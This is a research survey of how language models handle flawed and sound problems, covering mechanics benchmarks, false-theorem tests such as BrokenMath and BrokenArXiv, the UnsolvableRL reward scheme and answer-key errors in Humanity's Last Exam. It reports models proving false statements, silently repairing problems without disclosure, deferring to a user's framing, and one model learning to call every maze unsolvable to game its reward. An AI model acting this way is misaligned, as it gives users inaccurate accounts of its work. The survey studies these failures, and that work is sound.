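| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
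| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On these problems, the 13 models other than gpt-oss-120b were far more likely to accept a flawed setup than to reject a sound one. They failed to reject 111 of 390 flawed versions (28%) and rejected only 8 of 390 sound ones (2%).

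gpt-oss-120b rejected more flawed versions than Opus 4.8 did, but the only reason it gave was the difficulty of the calculations. Ranking the models only by how often they rejected flawed problems would put it above Opus 4.8, which stated the flaw in half of its replies.

Skill at solving the problems only partly explains the order. Across the whole group, better solvers tended to reject more flawed versions, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But GPT-5.5 solved 18 sound versions and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 25 and rejected 7. Even among the 25 pairs whose sound version Opus 4.8 solved, it rejected only 5 of the flawed ones.

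The 12 misses mentioned in the first section came from Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, which stated the flaw every time. Eleven of the 12 replies answered a corrected problem. Eight of these set the gauge reading aside, two from Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and one from Fable 5.1 treated a joint as loose although it was tight in the problem. In the twelfth miss, Opus 5 calculated with the impossible load and got a number that fits no possible state of the beam. Yang and Wang compared the returned numbers with the correct solutions, so the evidence for the corrections doesn't rest only on the AI classifiers.

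The older models more often failed to recognise the flaw. In 14 of its 30 replies, Sonnet 5 made a check that could reveal the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 made no such check in 21 replies. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but still gave numbers for the impossible state in 5 of those 8.

Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of more standard mechanics problems. When given no warning, 13 models raised no false alarms on them. The strongest models missed more flaws in these problems than in the harder ones. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed versions, GPT-6-Astra rejected 16 and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected 13. The seven best solvers missed 43 flaws in total, and in 25 of those cases the reply contained no check or mention of the flaw. These models may be less likely to check a problem that looks routine, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the standard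 problems also contained other kinds of flaw, such as missing data.

### Adding a "flawed" option

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label when a model has understood a problem well enough to know it is impossible. About a day after the first test, Yang and Wang reran four Anthropic models with both the original answer format and a new one that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Neither format included an instruction to check the problem. The table shows how the results changed under the new format.

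| Model | Flawed versions rejected | Sound versions solved | Sound versions rejected | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, three models rejected far more flawed problems, but three models also solved fewer sound ones. For Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flawed problems, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because Yang and Wang reached a usage limit, and six of its replies to flawed versions in the original format never arrived.

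The format probably helped the models notice flaws, as well as giving them a better word for the ones they had already noticed. Opus 4.8 had stated the flaw in only 15 of its 30 replies in the first test, but it rejected all 30 flawed versions when it could call them "flawed". Requesting the type of defect also hints that there may be one.

An explicit warning had similar effects. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang told all 14 models to check for flaws and also offered the "flawed" option. Every model that had missed a flaw now rejected more flawed versions, but five models raised more false alarms, with up to three among the nine sound versions. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine flawed versions, and with the warning it handled both versions correctly on only four pairs, down from seven.

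The retest also showed that a single score can be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed versions in three earlier runs but only 12 in the new run with the same prompt. It still solved 28 of the 30 sound versions. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies this much. Small differences in the first table therefore mean little. The 30 pairs contain only five kinds of flaw. Yang and Wang also chose the problem types partly because Sonnet 5 had failed on them, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

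### Contradictions and false theorems

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Premise Critique Bench, a set of 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors. In its opening example, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. The problem then gives the German share as 20%. One model used the 10% figure and answered that 20 books are in Spanish. Another pointed out the contradiction, chose the 20% figure and answered 15.

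Most of the 15 models in the study rarely mentioned an error unless the prompt told them to look for one. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 4.0% of the flawed problems without the instruction and 74.2% with it. The best result without the instruction was 40.5%, from DeepSeek-V3. These rates don't show how many false alarms the instruction caused, because they count only flawed problems. In half of the set, the error lies in a worked solution supplied with the question, so the test measures both finding faults in a problem and finding faults in someone's reasoning.

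In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) asked models to prove 501 false statements. A language model created the statements by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed them. A false theorem is a cleaner test than a contradictory word problem because the statement makes sense but is wrong. GPT-5 did best, but it still offered a proof of the false statement in 28.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

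More recent scores come from MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). One of its tests, BrokenArXiv, gives models false statements from research mathematics to prove. Since August 2026, these statements have been earlier conjectures or predictions that a new paper refutes. A model earns 3 points for saying that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it has changed the statement or can't prove it, 1 for proving a changed statement without disclosing the change, and 0 for claiming to prove the original.

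A model that always replied "I can't prove this" would score 66.7%. On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, a gap too small to rank them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0%, DeepSeek V4.1 49.7% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. These three scores are below 66.7%, so the models must often have claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so.

Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true counterparts of 53 false statements from the September edition, with two attempts at each.

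| GPT-6.1 Sol's reply | 106 attempts at false statements | 106 attempts at true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the statement was false | 55 | 2 |
| Admitted an incomplete proof | 49 | 34 |
| Claimed a full proof | 2 | 70 |

The model rarely called a sound problem flawed or claimed to prove a false statement. All four of its mistakes about whether a statement was true came from one question, where it called a sound problem flawed because it relied on a published "theorem" from 1996 that the new paper refutes. The model did much better than GPT-5 did on BrokenMath, but the two tests used different statements, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of progress.

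All of these tests use planted flaws or statements chosen because they were false. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 99 flaws that arose naturally in new problems that mathematicians and students submitted for a benchmark. Reviewers had rejected these problems because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only for explaining that the question has no well-defined answer as written, so refusing a problem as too difficult, as gpt-oss-120b did in mechanics, would count as wrong.

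GLM-5, the best of 11 models, diagnosed 49.5% of the flawed problems, while Qwen3-235B diagnosed 2.7%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores don't describe the strongest current ones. As in mechanics, solving sound problems and diagnosing flawed ones were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed fewer flawed problems than GLM-5 (41.4%) but solved more of the benchmark's hardest sound problems (30.4% versus 9.6%). Higher reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-120b solve more sound problems but not diagnose more flaws.

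At its normal setting, gpt-oss-120b diagnosed 43.8% of these flaws, although it had named none of the 30 in Yang and Wang's test. This is probably because many of the mechanics flaws show up only after a long calculation, which the model couldn't complete. How often a model notices flaws therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes to expose them.

### Why models answer flawed problems

A model that can't solve the sound version of a problem may be unable to tell that the flawed version is flawed. In BrokenMath, GPT-5 offered false proofs for 20.8% of the altered proof problems whose originals it had solved, and for 47.2% of those whose originals it hadn't. But inability can't be the whole explanation, because models also miss flaws in problems whose sound versions they can solve, and flaws that they recognise when asked.

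Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, measured the second kind of miss with faulty science questions written by students. GPT-4 answered yes 88.1% of the time when asked whether a question had a problem, but pointed out the problem 34.9% of the time when asked to answer the question. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 95.0% and 10.8%. The true gap may be smaller, since every question was faulty and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the first test.

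Ahn and colleagues then read 646 pairs of GPT-4's replies in which it had recognised the flaw only when asked. In about 35% of them, it had gone straight to the arithmetic. In one question, a pile of cards starts with 543 clubs, and Jake holds 561 clubs from the pile and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 without pointing out that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were. In about another 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

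Reward training may encourage this habit, since it often gives models no credit for objecting to a question. Shi and colleagues restored refusals with a few unanswerable problems, which supports this explanation. Yang and Wang consider this explanation consistent with their results, but they didn't design their experiment to test it.

The remedy may not carry over easily to harder problems. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B mostly on its own good replies to false theorems, and its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. They used imitation rather than reward, so the two results don't contradict each other.

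Another explanation is that models comply with the user, whose request to prove a theorem implies that it is true. Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They conclude that the model argues for whichever side the user requests, regardless of its own judgment. However, a model that couldn't tell which statement was true would also attempt both proofs, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen3-4B had recognised the theorems as false.

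Some results are hard to explain by deference to the user. Petrov and colleagues staged conversations in which the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were largely unaffected, but the weaker models offered false proofs more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. This fits a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text better than it fits deference. Dekoninck and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that let models say whether a statement was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones, so some bias towards acceptance remained.

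A model that accepts a false statement can blame its own reasoning instead of the statement. On the March 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues let models criticise and revise their proofs up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's barely changed, from 12.1% to 12.5%. In the most common failure, models found gaps in their proofs and tried to fill them, although the gaps existed because the statement was false. A general instruction to look for mistakes in their own work can encourage this error, which is the opposite of blaming a sound problem.

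### Repairing the question

A model that notices a flaw can also repair the problem and answer the new version. In a *silent repair*, it does this without saying that it has changed anything. People often make silent repairs too. Someone asked for the area of a "rectangel" can just calculate it, because pointing out the misspelling wouldn't help the person asking.

Repairing a flawed problem is risky when more than one repair is possible. In the library problem, nothing shows which percentage is wrong, and the two choices give different answers. The impossible rectangle from the first section, with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 26, also has several possible repairs. Changing the area to 24 gives sides of 4 and 6, changing it to 25 gives a square, and changing the perimeter to 30 gives sides of 2 and 13. A model that answers "4 and 6" without mentioning the flaw has guessed what the user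 meant.

Ignoring the gauge is a natural way to repair the beam problem, because the other data are enough to determine the answer. In a textbook exercise, that may be what the author would want. With a real beam, an engineer might instead need to keep the gauge reading and correct the stated load or stiffness, since either could be wrong. Fable 5.1 at least told the reader about the contradiction, so an engineer could decide which data to trust.

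Silent repair is most misleading in a proof, because the purpose of a proof is to establish an exact statement. One false statement in BrokenArXiv is about sets in every dimension from two up, but it holds in two dimensions and fails in three. No model caught the flaw. Most proved the two-dimensional case and assumed the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote that the result "trivially embeds" in higher dimensions. A reader who trusted the proof would believe a false theorem, even though much of the argument might be correct.

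The tests score repairs differently. Petrov and colleagues don't count a reply as a failure if it recovers the original theorem without disproving the false one, though they prefer an open correction. Dekoninck and colleagues give one point out of three for a silent repair and two for an acknowledged one. Li and colleagues give credit to any reply that clearly explains the flaw, even if it then answers the problem, whereas Yang and Wang count such a reply as a miss if its status is "solved". Fable 5.1's reply about the beam would therefore pass one test and fail another.

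The right rule depends on who uses the answer. A person who reads the whole reply will see an explanation wherever it appears. But in 5 of the 11 repairs by the three recent models, the explanation appeared only in the prose. Software that reads only the fields at the end of the reply can't distinguish these open repairs from silent ones.

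## Sound problems that models call flawed

Tests that use flawed problems mostly detect when models object too little. To show that a model has instead blamed a sound problem for its own mistake, researchers need a provably sound problem, a reply that calls it unsolvable or mistaken, and a reasoning trace in which the model's error produced the apparent contradiction. The misread rectangle example meets all three conditions, and rerunning the model from a corrected first line would test whether the misreading caused the objection.

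Giving up and answering incorrectly are both easy to confuse with calling a sound problem flawed. A model that writes "I can't work this out" has failed but hasn't made a false claim about the problem, and one that answers "5 and 5" has only given a wrong answer. Test results often mix these failures up. For example, Yang and Wang counted gpt-oss-120b's admissions of difficulty as rejections of sound problems.

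A model can also raise a false alarm without making any mistake in its trace, for example by guessing that a hard problem must be flawed. The false alarm rate is therefore an upper limit on how often models blame sound problems for their own mistakes, as long as it includes complaints that appear in the prose but not in the final answer. If a model "corrects" a sound problem and answers its own version, a program that reads only the final answer will record an ordinary wrong answer instead of a false alarm.

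### Puzzles with a known status

Peng and colleagues designed their test to distinguish these replies. Their instructions let a model give an answer, write "unsolvable" if it concludes the problem has no solution, or write "Beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning. The test set, part of a collection called UnsolvableQA, has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems.

Most of the problems are puzzles that a program can check completely. For the Game of 24, the program tried every way of combining each set of numbers, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If no combination made 24, it kept the set as an unsolvable problem. To make a maze unsolvable, it placed an obstacle on the route and searched the maze to confirm that there was no other way through. Other programs checked the network puzzles, which require a route that visits every point once, and the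 Hitori puzzles, in which the player shades cells of a number grid until no row or column repeats a number.

No program can check competition mathematics this way, so Peng and colleagues started from solved problems. A DeepSeek model solved a problem and planned a contradiction, and a model then wrote a new question around it. One such question defines N as the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one digit is changed to 1, which makes N 5694. Dividing N by 1,000 gives a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 694, which sum to 699. The question also includes the condition that N and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6.

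DeepSeek-R1 then looked for the contradiction. If it didn't find one, Peng and colleagues gave it the planned contradiction and asked again. This makes the mathematics labels less certain than the puzzle labels, although people checked the final test set.

### Three rewards

Peng and colleagues also built a training method, UnsolvableRL, which gives a separate reward for each kind of reply:

- *Accuracy.* A right answer to a solvable problem earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.
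- *Detection.* Calling an unsolvable problem unsolvable earns 1, and answering it earns 0. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs 0.5.
- *Calibration.* Writing "Beyond my capabilities" earns λ × (τ − β), where β is the share of the model's attempts in the current group that were right, τ is a target accuracy and λ sets the size of the reward.

The model makes 12 attempts in each group. If τ is 0.4 and 3 of the 12 are right, β is 0.25 and admitting inability adds 0.15λ to the reward. If 9 are right, the same admission subtracts 0.35λ. The target τ rises from 0.4 towards 1 during training, because otherwise a model that improved past 40% would no longer be rewarded for admitting that a problem is too hard.

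### When calling a problem unsolvable pays

The penalty of 0.5 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model believes that a problem is flawed with probability p, and that it would solve the problem with probability ε if it were sound. An attempt earns nothing on a flawed problem, so its average reward is (1 − p) × ε. Writing "unsolvable" earns 1 if the problem is flawed and ρ if it is sound, where ρ is zero or negative, for an average of p + (1 − p) × ρ. The second amount is larger when

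p > (ε − ρ) / (1 + ε − ρ)

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a sound problem and false alarms carry no penalty, it scores higher on average by calling the problem unsolvable whenever the probability of a flaw is above 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. That includes a problem with a 90% chance of being sound. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%. For a model with a 90% chance of solving the problem, the threshold is about 47% without the penalty and 58% with it. The incentive to raise false alarms is therefore strongest on the problems that the model is least likely to solve.

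Ordinary scoring against an answer key has the opposite effect. If answering "unsolvable" never receives credit, attempting the problem always scores at least as well, however strongly the model suspects a flaw. Scoring can therefore make a model object too often or too rarely, even if its ability to spot flaws stays the same.

The calculation also shows how false alarms could arise without any error in the trace. A model could learn to write "unsolvable" whenever a problem looks hard, even if it has found no contradiction. How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on how common flawed problems are, which the next section examines.

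### Wrong answers or false alarms?

UnsolvableRL improved both scores for Qwen3-4B. The table gives averages over seven test sets. The last column is 100% minus the percentage of solvable problems the model solved. This is the highest possible false alarm rate, because a model can't both solve a problem and call it unsolvable.

| Model | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected | Most possible false alarms |
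|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4% | 38.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 69.4% | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0% | 41.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 25.5% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 45.9% | 66.6% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4% | 84.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4% | 84.1% | 2.6% |

On the competition mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro called at most 5% of the sound problems unsolvable, but it failed to detect 79% of the flawed ones.

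The weaker models are harder to judge because Peng and colleagues do not report false alarms separately. When a model fails on a solvable problem, it may have given a wrong answer, called the problem unsolvable or admitted that it couldn't solve it. The results on individual puzzles give some evidence of which occurred.

On Hitori, untrained Qwen3-4B solved 34.5% of the solvable grids and detected only 6.5% of the unsolvable ones. Since it rarely called even unsolvable grids unsolvable, it probably didn't often say so about solvable ones, and most of its failures on those were probably wrong answers. GPT-5.1 at low effort shows the same pattern, solving 6% and detecting 12%.

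On mazes, by contrast, many of untrained Qwen3-1.7B's failures on solvable problems were probably false alarms. It solved none of the 200 solvable mazes but called 86% of the blocked easy ones and 80% of the blocked hard ones unsolvable, and it never admitted inability. A model that called every maze unsolvable would score 0% on solvable mazes and 100% on blocked ones. The low baseline scores therefore mix false alarms with other failures, so the 56.6% of solvable problems that Qwen3-4B failed to solve does not measure its false alarm rate.

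Training did not fix the smaller model's behaviour on mazes. It still solved none, and its detection on the easy ones rose to 95%. The training set, which contains 100 solvable mazes and 59 blocked ones, helps explain this. A model that calls every maze unsolvable gains 59 points and loses 50 in penalties, which is still better than the zero it would get by attempting routes it can't find. The model could have scored higher by admitting inability, depending on λ, but it did so on less than 7% of mazes.

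The larger model, Qwen3-4B, learned to tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones. After training, it solved 96.5% of the solvable easy mazes and detected 98.9% of the blocked ones, so it wrongly called at most 3.5% of the solvable ones blocked. Its gains outside the training puzzles were smaller. On competition mathematics, detection rose from 14.8% to 40.4% and accuracy from 67.9% to 69.6%. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, detection rose from 0% to 15.8%.

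### Removing the penalty or the flawed problems

Peng and colleagues then repeated the training with and without unsolvable problems, and with and without the penalty for false alarms. Each cell in the table gives the share of solvable problems the model solved after 120 training steps, followed by the share of unsolvable problems it detected.

| Training problems | Penalty | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
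|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable only | No | 57.7% / 62.6% | 22.2% / 68.8% |
| Solvable only | Yes | 65.2% / 44.4% | 26.5% / 4.2% |
| Both kinds | No | 60.6% / 84.8% | 21.6% / 85.0% |
| Both kinds | Yes | 62.6% / 81.5% | 24.2% / 74.2% |

The two versions trained only on solvable problems provide more evidence about false alarms than the main results do. Every reply of "unsolvable" during their training was a false alarm, so the penalty would never have applied if the models hadn't raised any. Yet Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate fell from 68.8% to 4.2%, and it no longer detected any blocked mazes. This is good evidence that the model had been calling solvable training problems unsolvable, although each version had only one training run. It doesn't show how often the model did so, or whether errors in its reasoning led to these replies.

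The same comparison shows that penalizing false alarms without giving a model any real flaws to find can make it miss real flaws later. In the Game of 24, the penalty raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 83.0% to 90.5% but cut its detection of impossible sets from 92.0% to 12.5%. Before the penalty, the model had distinguished solvable from impossible sets well, raising false alarms on at most 17% of the solvable ones.

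The penalty did much less damage when the training set included both kinds of problem. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 2.0 points and its detection fell by 3.3. After 40 steps, accuracy was only 0.9 points higher with a penalty of 2 than with a penalty of 0.5, while detection was 6.4 points lower.

### Older attempts at the same trade-off

Researchers had met this trade-off before. *VC Search* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model translated a word problem into variables and equations. A solver program then checked whether any values satisfied all the equations. If it found no valid solution, the system rejected the problem.

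With this design, misreading a sound problem almost automatically leads the system to call it flawed. If the model mistranslates the sound rectangle problem as x + y = 20 and xy = 24, the solver correctly reports that no whole numbers fit, and the system rejects the question. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their system may wrongly reject sound problems that it can't express in the solver's language.

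Their system normally starts from a draft translation and refines it one variable at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rejected 74.8% of flawed problems and solved 77.8% of sound ones. Without the draft, it rejected 90.0% of flawed problems, so it would look better on a test of flawed problems alone, but it solved only 22.8% of sound ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to the system rejecting too many problems.

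Their combined score has a similar weakness. It gives one point for rejecting a flawed problem or solving a sound one, and half a point for rejecting a sound one. On their balanced mix of problems, a system that rejected everything would score 75%, more than any result they report for that mix. A model that correctly identifies a problem as sound but has less than a 50% chance of solving it would score higher on average by rejecting it.

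More recent methods lose less accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, monitored the activations of five reasoning models for signs that a question was unanswerable, then encouraged the model to abstain. On difficult mathematics, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output went from abstaining on 16.9% of unanswerable questions to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. No model lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy. Unless other gains hid the losses, the method replaced few right answers with false alarms, though it could have replaced any number of wrong answers with false alarms without affecting accuracy.

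Liu and colleagues also checked the models' reasons for abstaining. The Llama model abstained on 60.9% of the unanswerable questions but gave a correct reason on only 53.2%. In the other abstentions, it reached the right verdict without correctly explaining the flaw, like the model that reports a typo in the impossible rectangle because it misread "perimeter". Liu and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" for unanswerable questions, so that reply alone doesn't show whether a model was calling the question flawed or admitting it couldn't answer.

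### Current models near a physical limit

The best evidence about current models comes from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, October 2026), which tested 12 models on new problems about loaded beams and spinning disks. Yang and Wang calculated the load at which each beam would collapse or the speed at which each disk would burst, then set the stated load or speed a known distance above or below that limit, in some cases only 0.3% away. Near the limit, even a small error could lead a model to mistake a sound problem for an impossible one.

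Eleven of the models called none of their 38 sound problems flawed, although a few runs ended without an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna called 18 of its 38 flawed. It was also the weakest solver by a wide margin, solving 2 of the 20 sound beam problems and 4 of the 18 sound disk problems.

In a follow-up with 20 new sound disks, GPT-6-Luna rejected between 10 and 13 of them in each version that asked for a full answer. Its reasons included the difficulty of the problem, the claim that the solution was not unique, and wrong values for the burst speed. The last reason resembles the pattern of unfair blame, because a model that calculates too low a burst speed will conclude that a safe speed is impossible. But Yang and Wang group the three reasons, so the share of each is unclear.

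When asked only whether the disk could reach the stated speed, GPT-6-Luna rejected none of the sound disks and still rejected 14 of the 20 flawed ones. It could therefore recognise the sound disks when it had nothing else to calculate. The full problem also required calculating stresses and permanent deformation, and difficulties with those calculations probably account for many of the sound disks it rejected there.

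Incentives stated in the prompt also affected how often models rejected sound problems. Yang and Wang told eight models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9 and "cannot solve" scored 0. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than "cannot solve" only when the model has a more than 90% chance of being right. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 then rejected 16 of 20 sound beam problems, up from none. Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 flawed disk problems, up from 5, and none of the sound ones.

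Haiku's 16 rejections don't necessarily show that it judged the problems flawed, because under these rules a model that is 70% sure of its answer should choose "cannot solve" even if it has no doubts about the problem.

### Internal signals and stated verdicts

A model can also raise a false alarm in the last stage of a reply, when it turns its reasoning into a verdict. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied this stage in seven open models, using 313 sound mathematics problems and 1,102 flawed variants. They trained one classifier on the models' activations to predict whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable.

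The two classifiers relied on different directions in the activations. When a prompt included a hint that a problem might be unsolvable, the signal for the verdict usually changed more often than the signal for true solvability. The models rejected far more flawed problems, while false alarms on sound ones stayed low in every model. This held even when the prompt described the problem as very likely unsolvable, so a misleading suggestion alone did not make these models reject many sound problems.

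Xiros and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's activations in the direction associated with an "unsolvable" verdict. At the strongest settings, the model rejected 60% to 80% of the same sound problems, up from about 1% without the push. When the researchers applied the push only where the other classifier predicted a flaw, false alarms stayed low. Neither version affected the verdicts of the Gemma and Llama models they tried, so the mechanism may be specific to the Qwen models.

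Xiros and colleagues describe the signal for true solvability as the model's knowledge, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They trained the classifier for this signal on the correct labels, so it may detect traces of the editing, such as a missing number, that the model never uses to judge the problem. They also didn't examine whether false alarms resulted from errors in the reasoning.

### English, French and Greek

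If models tend to mistake their own failures for flaws in the problem, they should call more sound problems flawed in languages in which they solve fewer problems. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) partly tests this by translating the same problems into French and Greek and testing six open models, two of which had been adapted to one of those languages.

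Results for the Gemma and Qwen models fit the prediction. When the prompt allowed them to call a problem unsolvable, they caught flawed problems at similar rates in English, French and Greek, but gave more false alarms in French and Greek than in English. They were also less accurate on sound problems in Greek. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 52.1% in English and 43.5% in Greek.

Weaker reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however, because under an ordinary prompt both Qwen models solved fewer problems in Greek than in English but also raised fewer false alarms. The models adapted to French and Greek also give reason for doubt, since each caught more flawed problems in its own language but raised many more false alarms. This suggests that adaptation made them more likely to call a problem flawed, whether or not it was.

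Translation errors may also have contributed by introducing flaws into a few of the "sound" problems. Reviewers accepted 97% of a sample of the French translations and 95% of the Greek ones.

The "less faithful" in the title refers to how often a model's verdict matched a classifier's prediction from the model's activations. Qwen3-4B's verdicts matched 69.1% of the time in English and 72.8% in both French and Greek. Llama-3.1-8B was the only other model with a significant difference between languages, and its verdicts matched more often in English. About 78% of the problems were flawed, so a model can match an accurate classifier more often by writing "unsolvable" more often, even if it also raises more false alarms.

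### The missing count

Researchers could measure unfair blame directly by collecting failed attempts at sound problems and counting those in which the model blames the question. Few published error analyses do this, and most have no category for such blame.

*CritICL* (2026), for example, gives its annotating model eight fixed labels for wrong mathematics solutions, including misinterpretation of the problem and sign errors in arithmetic, but none for a solution that calls the problem flawed. *PhysElite* (2026), which covers olympiad physics, has six error types, which include misreading the stated conditions but not disputing them. An annotator using either scheme would label the misread rectangle as a misreading and would not record the false report of a typo.

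Rare complaints can also go unreported when researchers combine small categories. *ComBench* (2026) sorts failed combinatorics proofs by their main error and merges mathematical errors that make up less than 2% of cases into a general category. It reports that in 20% of the failures, the model proved or optimised the wrong statement. If a model misreads a sound problem, its proof could be counted in that group whether or not the model also complained about the question.

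An older study, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), suggests that such complaints were rare in difficult proofs. Models attempting problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad almost always claimed to have solved them. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution, without blaming the problem. Lee's study of essay judgements did count complaints about the text or the setup, but its task had no reasoning error that a reader could trace.

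## How often the problem or the test is really at fault

To judge whether to believe a model's next complaint about a problem, a user needs to know how common flawed problems are as well as how often the model raises false alarms. Suppose that 5% of problems are flawed, and that a model flags 90% of the flawed ones and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 problems, it flags 450 of the 500 flawed ones and 285 of the 9,500 sound ones, so about 61% of its 735 complaints are right.

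| Share of problems flawed | Flawed problems flagged | Sound problems flagged | Complaints that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 23% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 285 of 9,500 | 61% |
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 240 of 8,000 | 88% |

The model is equally good at spotting flaws in every row, but most of its complaints are wrong in the first row and right in the last. These rates are illustrative but plausible. In the mechanics test by Yang and Wang, the 13 models other than gpt-oss-120b rejected about 72% of flawed problems and 2% of sound ones. If 5% of problems were flawed, about 65% of their rejections would be right. Someone has to audit the problems to know which row applies.

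### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Its 2,500 questions are hard to answer and therefore hard to check. In July 2025, the research company FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI's own later check found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

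In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole collection. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which showed the reviewers where models and answer key disagreed. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a final group chose between the corrections or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The reviewers could not settle whether the other 689 were valid.

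The 46% overstates how often the question or the key was wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough correction. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10.0 points across all the text-only questions. If the changed questions account for the whole rise, they make up about 26% (10.0/38.0) of the text-only set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models in the results table.

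Some faults make a question impossible to answer. One chemistry question gave contradictory molecular masses, so it had no correct answer until the reviewers fixed them. More often, only the answer key was wrong. A computer science question asked how often a language model would accept words proposed by an identical model. The correct answer is always, but the key gave a lower rate because its author had mistaken small numerical differences between the routines that run a model on a graphics chip for a property of the method.

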